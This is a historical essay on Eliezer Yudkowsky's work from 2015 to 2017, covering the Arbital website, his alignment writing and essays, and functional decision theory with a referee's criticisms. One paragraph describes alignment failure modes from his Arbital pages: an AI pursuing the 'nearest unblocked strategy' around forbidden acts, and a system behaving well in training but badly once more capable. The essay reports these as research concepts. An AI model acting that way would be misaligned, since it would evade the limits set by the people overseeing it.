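In 2015 Yudkowsky finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long novel in which Harry, raised on science, tries to apply it to magic. Just before the last chapter appeared, MIRI released *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of his essays on reasoning. Most of the essays were several years old, and he had been publishing the novel chapter by chapter since 2010, so the two books are little evidence of how he spent 2015. The novel had introduced many of MIRI's donors and researchers to the institute.

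Yudkowsky still did some research. He discussed machines that reason about themselves at one of the summer workshops, and worked on decision theory with Soares and Fallenstein. But he is listed as an author on little of the published work. In his review of 2015, Malo Bourgon listed 21 papers and unpublished results on the agent foundations agenda, some of them based on earlier research. Fallenstein is an author of ten, Soares of nine and Yudkowsky of two: the corrigibility report and some results on decision theory that he and Soares had not yet published.

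### Arbital

Yudkowsky also spent part of these years on Arbital, a website meant as a successor to Wikipedia. In the summer of 2014 he proposed the idea to a programmer named Alexei Andreev, who looked into similar projects, found that practically all of them were dead, and said no. In January 2015 Andreev changed his mind and founded a company to build it. He had been donating a large part of his earnings to MIRI, at a level Soares called "amazing", and stopped in order to start the company.

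Each page on Arbital was to explain one concept, and the site would put together a series of pages for each reader based on what that person already knew. Once this worked, Yudkowsky wanted to add debates, ratings and a reputation system for users. He designed the site and Andreev wrote the code. Andreev did not understand the whole plan until the summer of 2015, and Yudkowsky later set it out in a 55-page document.

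In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev (2018) described a long disagreement about when to look for users. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from the people who tried it. Yudkowsky thought users could not give useful opinions about a product they had never seen, and he believed he could tell whether it was any good. At the end of 2015 they opened a private version for MIRI, but it took many months for anyone there besides Yudkowsky to start using it.

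Two more people joined the company in 2016. The team thought that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become widely respected, so they concentrated on explaining mathematics. Yudkowsky wrote a popular guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Many people wanted to read such explanations, but very few were willing to write them. At its height the site had about a dozen regular contributors and, as far as Andreev could remember, between 50 and 200 readers a day.

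In August 2016 the company behind Arbital raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, the team stopped letting him direct the product. They could not predict what he would want next, he often overruled them, and he wasn't in the office every day to settle questions. They turned Arbital into a discussion site, which did not catch on either. In 2017 two of the three team members left, and Andreev, exhausted, gave up at the end of the year and arranged to hand the software over to MIRI.

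Yudkowsky replied that the team had never built the features meant to reward people for writing, and that he had never expected the versions they did build to attract many users. Nobody can test that now. But he read Andreev's account before it was published, so its description of how they worked together is probably fair. It is also the most detailed public record of how Yudkowsky's informal authority worked in practice. He had the final say without a manager's title, and the work slowed down when he was not there to make decisions.

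### What he wrote there

Yudkowsky's Arbital pages outlasted the company. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) puts his contribution at roughly 250,000 words, mostly on AI alignment. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* dates the best writing on Arbital, by Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others, to about 2015 to 2017. Its editors thought too few people had read it, perhaps because Arbital never became popular.

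Many of the pages name a way an AI system could go wrong. One is "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid a harmful act but the machine still has the goal that made it attractive, the machine will look for the most similar act that nobody thought to forbid. In a "context disaster", a system behaves well during training and badly once it is more capable or in new surroundings. AI researchers now usually call this misgeneralisation.

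In other pages, Yudkowsky wrote about mild optimisation, a problem in Jessica Taylor's machine-learning agenda, using the example of a machine that is asked to paint one car pink, does so and stops. He also wrote about the "pivotal act", a single act that would make a large difference to the very distant future. The strategy MIRI published in December 2017 depends on using a limited AI for such an act. Yudkowsky was working on the concepts behind that strategy, though the pages do not prove that it was his idea.

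### Lectures and essays, 2016–2017

In August 2016 MIRI said that Yudkowsky and Soares would divide their time between research and explanatory writing, Yudkowsky on alignment theory and Soares on strategy and forecasting. By March 2017 they had a large amount of material and were starting to edit it, which MIRI expected to take a long time. Some of this material was probably the writing on Arbital, since the subject and dates match.

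Yudkowsky also spoke to academic audiences. Stanford's Symbolic Systems programme, which combines computer science with philosophy, psychology and linguistics, made him its distinguished speaker for 2016. His lecture was called "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". He also spoke at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI, and was writing to Sam Harris, an author and podcast host, about doing a book or a recorded conversation with him.

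In the autumn of 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". When a fire alarm sounds, everyone in a building learns at the same moment that it is time to leave. Yudkowsky argued that nothing similar would happen with AI. Nobody knows how many more discoveries it will take to build a machine with general intelligence, and nobody will know after the next one either. In a passage that MIRI quoted in its newsletter, he wrote that he expected this uncertainty to last "until very near the end". Anyone waiting for a clear sign would therefore act too late. The essay publicly expressed a concern that MIRI's senior staff had already acted on that spring, when they decided that such machines might arrive sooner than they had thought.

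His book *Inadequate Equilibria* followed late that year. It is about when someone can reasonably expect to know better than experts and established institutions. According to the EA Forum's history of LessWrong, the book came out when the site relaunched, and the site serialised it. The book is not alignment research, but its subject mattered for MIRI, which had spent years telling AI researchers that they were overlooking a serious danger in their own field.

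### Functional decision theory

The main technical work published under Yudkowsky's name in these years is a theory of rational choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains it using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

A woman stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right about such choices 99 percent of the time has already predicted her choice and left. Box B contains the $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected her to leave box A behind.

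| Her choice | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, she should take both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in box B, and whether it is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more by taking box A too. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so people who follow it nearly always find box B empty. On average they receive 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. People who take only box B receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 on average, or $990,000.

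Taking only box B pays more on average even if the predictor is just slightly better than a coin toss. If the prediction is right with probability *a*, taking only box B pays an average of $1,000,000 × *a*, and taking both boxes pays an average of $1,000,000 × (1 − *a*) + $1,000. The first amount is larger whenever *a* is above 0.5005.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that the woman think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs and goals and gives back a choice. She should then ask which output would have the best results, counting every place where something computes that function or models it accurately, as the predictor does. They compared the woman and the predictor to a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, although neither affects the other.

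If the woman's function gives "take both", the predictor's model almost certainly gave the same answer and box B is empty. If it gives "take only box B", the box is almost certainly full. She therefore takes only box B.

Evidential decision theory, an older rival, gives the same advice for a different reason. It recommends whichever act would be the best news, and learning that one had left box A behind would be very good news about box B. MIRI illustrated the difference between the two theories with a homeowner who hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to fix. The homeowner then receives a letter from a reliable predictor, who sent it only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and the homeowner will refuse.

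Once the letter has come, paying would be good news, because it would mean that the house was sound, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But whether there are termites does not depend on the homeowner's decision or on a prediction of it. If there are termites, the homeowner loses $1,000,000 whether disposed to pay or to refuse. If there are none, a homeowner disposed to pay loses $1,000, and one disposed to refuse loses nothing. Functional decision theory therefore recommends refusing.

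Yudkowsky and Soares also argued against taking both of Newcomb's boxes. Before the prediction, a follower of causal decision theory would willingly sign a binding promise to take only one box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill box B. Functional decision theory gets the same result without the promise, so it is hard to see why a rational person should need one.

### What a referee thought of it

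The theory was slow to gain support among philosophers. In October 2016 Bensinger acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on the subject. A philosophy journal later rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. One of its referees explained in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, that the paper had already been through one round of major revisions and the editors were unwilling to allow the second round the referee had recommended.

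The referee thought that the paper made a significant point but that its advice was sometimes "insane". Suppose a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin someone. Under functional decision theory, the person should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. The referee replied that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. The referee admitted that neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises.

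The referee gave a more telling counterexample to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that followers of their theory do better than other people. In it, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist than not. Under the theory, he should therefore have children. Someone in the same position who followed causal decision theory would have none and be happier.

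The referee also suggested a simpler way to get some of the theory's benefits: changing what people want. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own will cooperate with the twin even under causal decision theory. This doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, but the referee thought such situations practically never arise. That may be true for people, but it is less clearly true for computer programs, which other programs can copy, run in advance or read line by line, as in Andrew Critch's work on the prisoner's dilemma.

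Yudkowsky and Soares had partly raised the most serious objection themselves. To compare her options, the woman must suppose that a function gives an output it does not in fact give. This is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. In standard logic, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so supposing that she takes both boxes would imply both that box B is empty and that it is full. Mathematicians often reason sensibly about unproven conjectures, but nobody had a general formal account of how to do it, and MIRI said the problem remained unsolved.

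To make a machine use the theory, a programmer would have to give it a way to work out, for any decision, what else in the world depends on the same function. The paper made a good case for what a theory of choice should achieve, but it did not supply that method. This gap is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem because the story states exactly what the predictor's choice depends on.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a related paper that presents the same theory, had more success. Levinstein and Soares made it from material cut from early drafts of the longer paper. MIRI announced the first version in March 2017, and *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published the paper in 2020. Yudkowsky was not a coauthor.

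### Two readings of his changing role

This record could mean that Yudkowsky withdrew from technical work as younger mathematicians took it over. He was not one of the five people who wrote the logical induction paper, which MIRI considered its best result of the period, and in 2016 he was due to spend much of his time explaining existing ideas. A colleague later divided MIRI's agent foundations research into three eras, named after Yudkowsky (up to 2013), Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and Scott Garrabrant (after 2016). The EA Forum's article says that he had made fan fiction his main focus by about 2013, but it gives this to explain why he wrote less for LessWrong, so it may not apply to his research.

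The timing is a problem for this reading. Yudkowsky had published few technical papers before the mathematicians came, and Muehlhauser thought that even then most of Yudkowsky's research was unpublished. His share of the papers looked smaller after the new researchers arrived because they wrote many more.

Author counts are also a poor guide to who had the ideas. Soares said in 2016 that he was still closely involved in writing papers, partly because he wrote quickly, and his name is on many of them. Yudkowsky helped draft the 2014 agenda but is not in the byline of the published overview.

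The other reading is that he moved towards choosing problems and doing research that MIRI kept private. He contributed to both of its research programmes, since he was also one of Taylor's co-authors on the machine-learning agenda. In 2017 he helped to develop the new directions that MIRI did not publish. Soares said in 2020 that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in this effort to make it their main work, which would be an odd thing to say if Yudkowsky had given up research years before.

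This second reading fits 2017 better, but it is less convincing for 2015 and 2016, when he put a good deal of his effort into a novel, a website and a guide to probability. In those years he seems to have been mostly a writer who also did some research, and much of his writing was about alignment.

The public record does not show how Yudkowsky divided his time between research and writing. MIRI said he would split his time but did not give proportions or say whether designing Arbital counted as part of his job. The private research is a larger uncertainty, because outsiders cannot tell which of its ideas were his or whether they were better than the ones his colleagues published.
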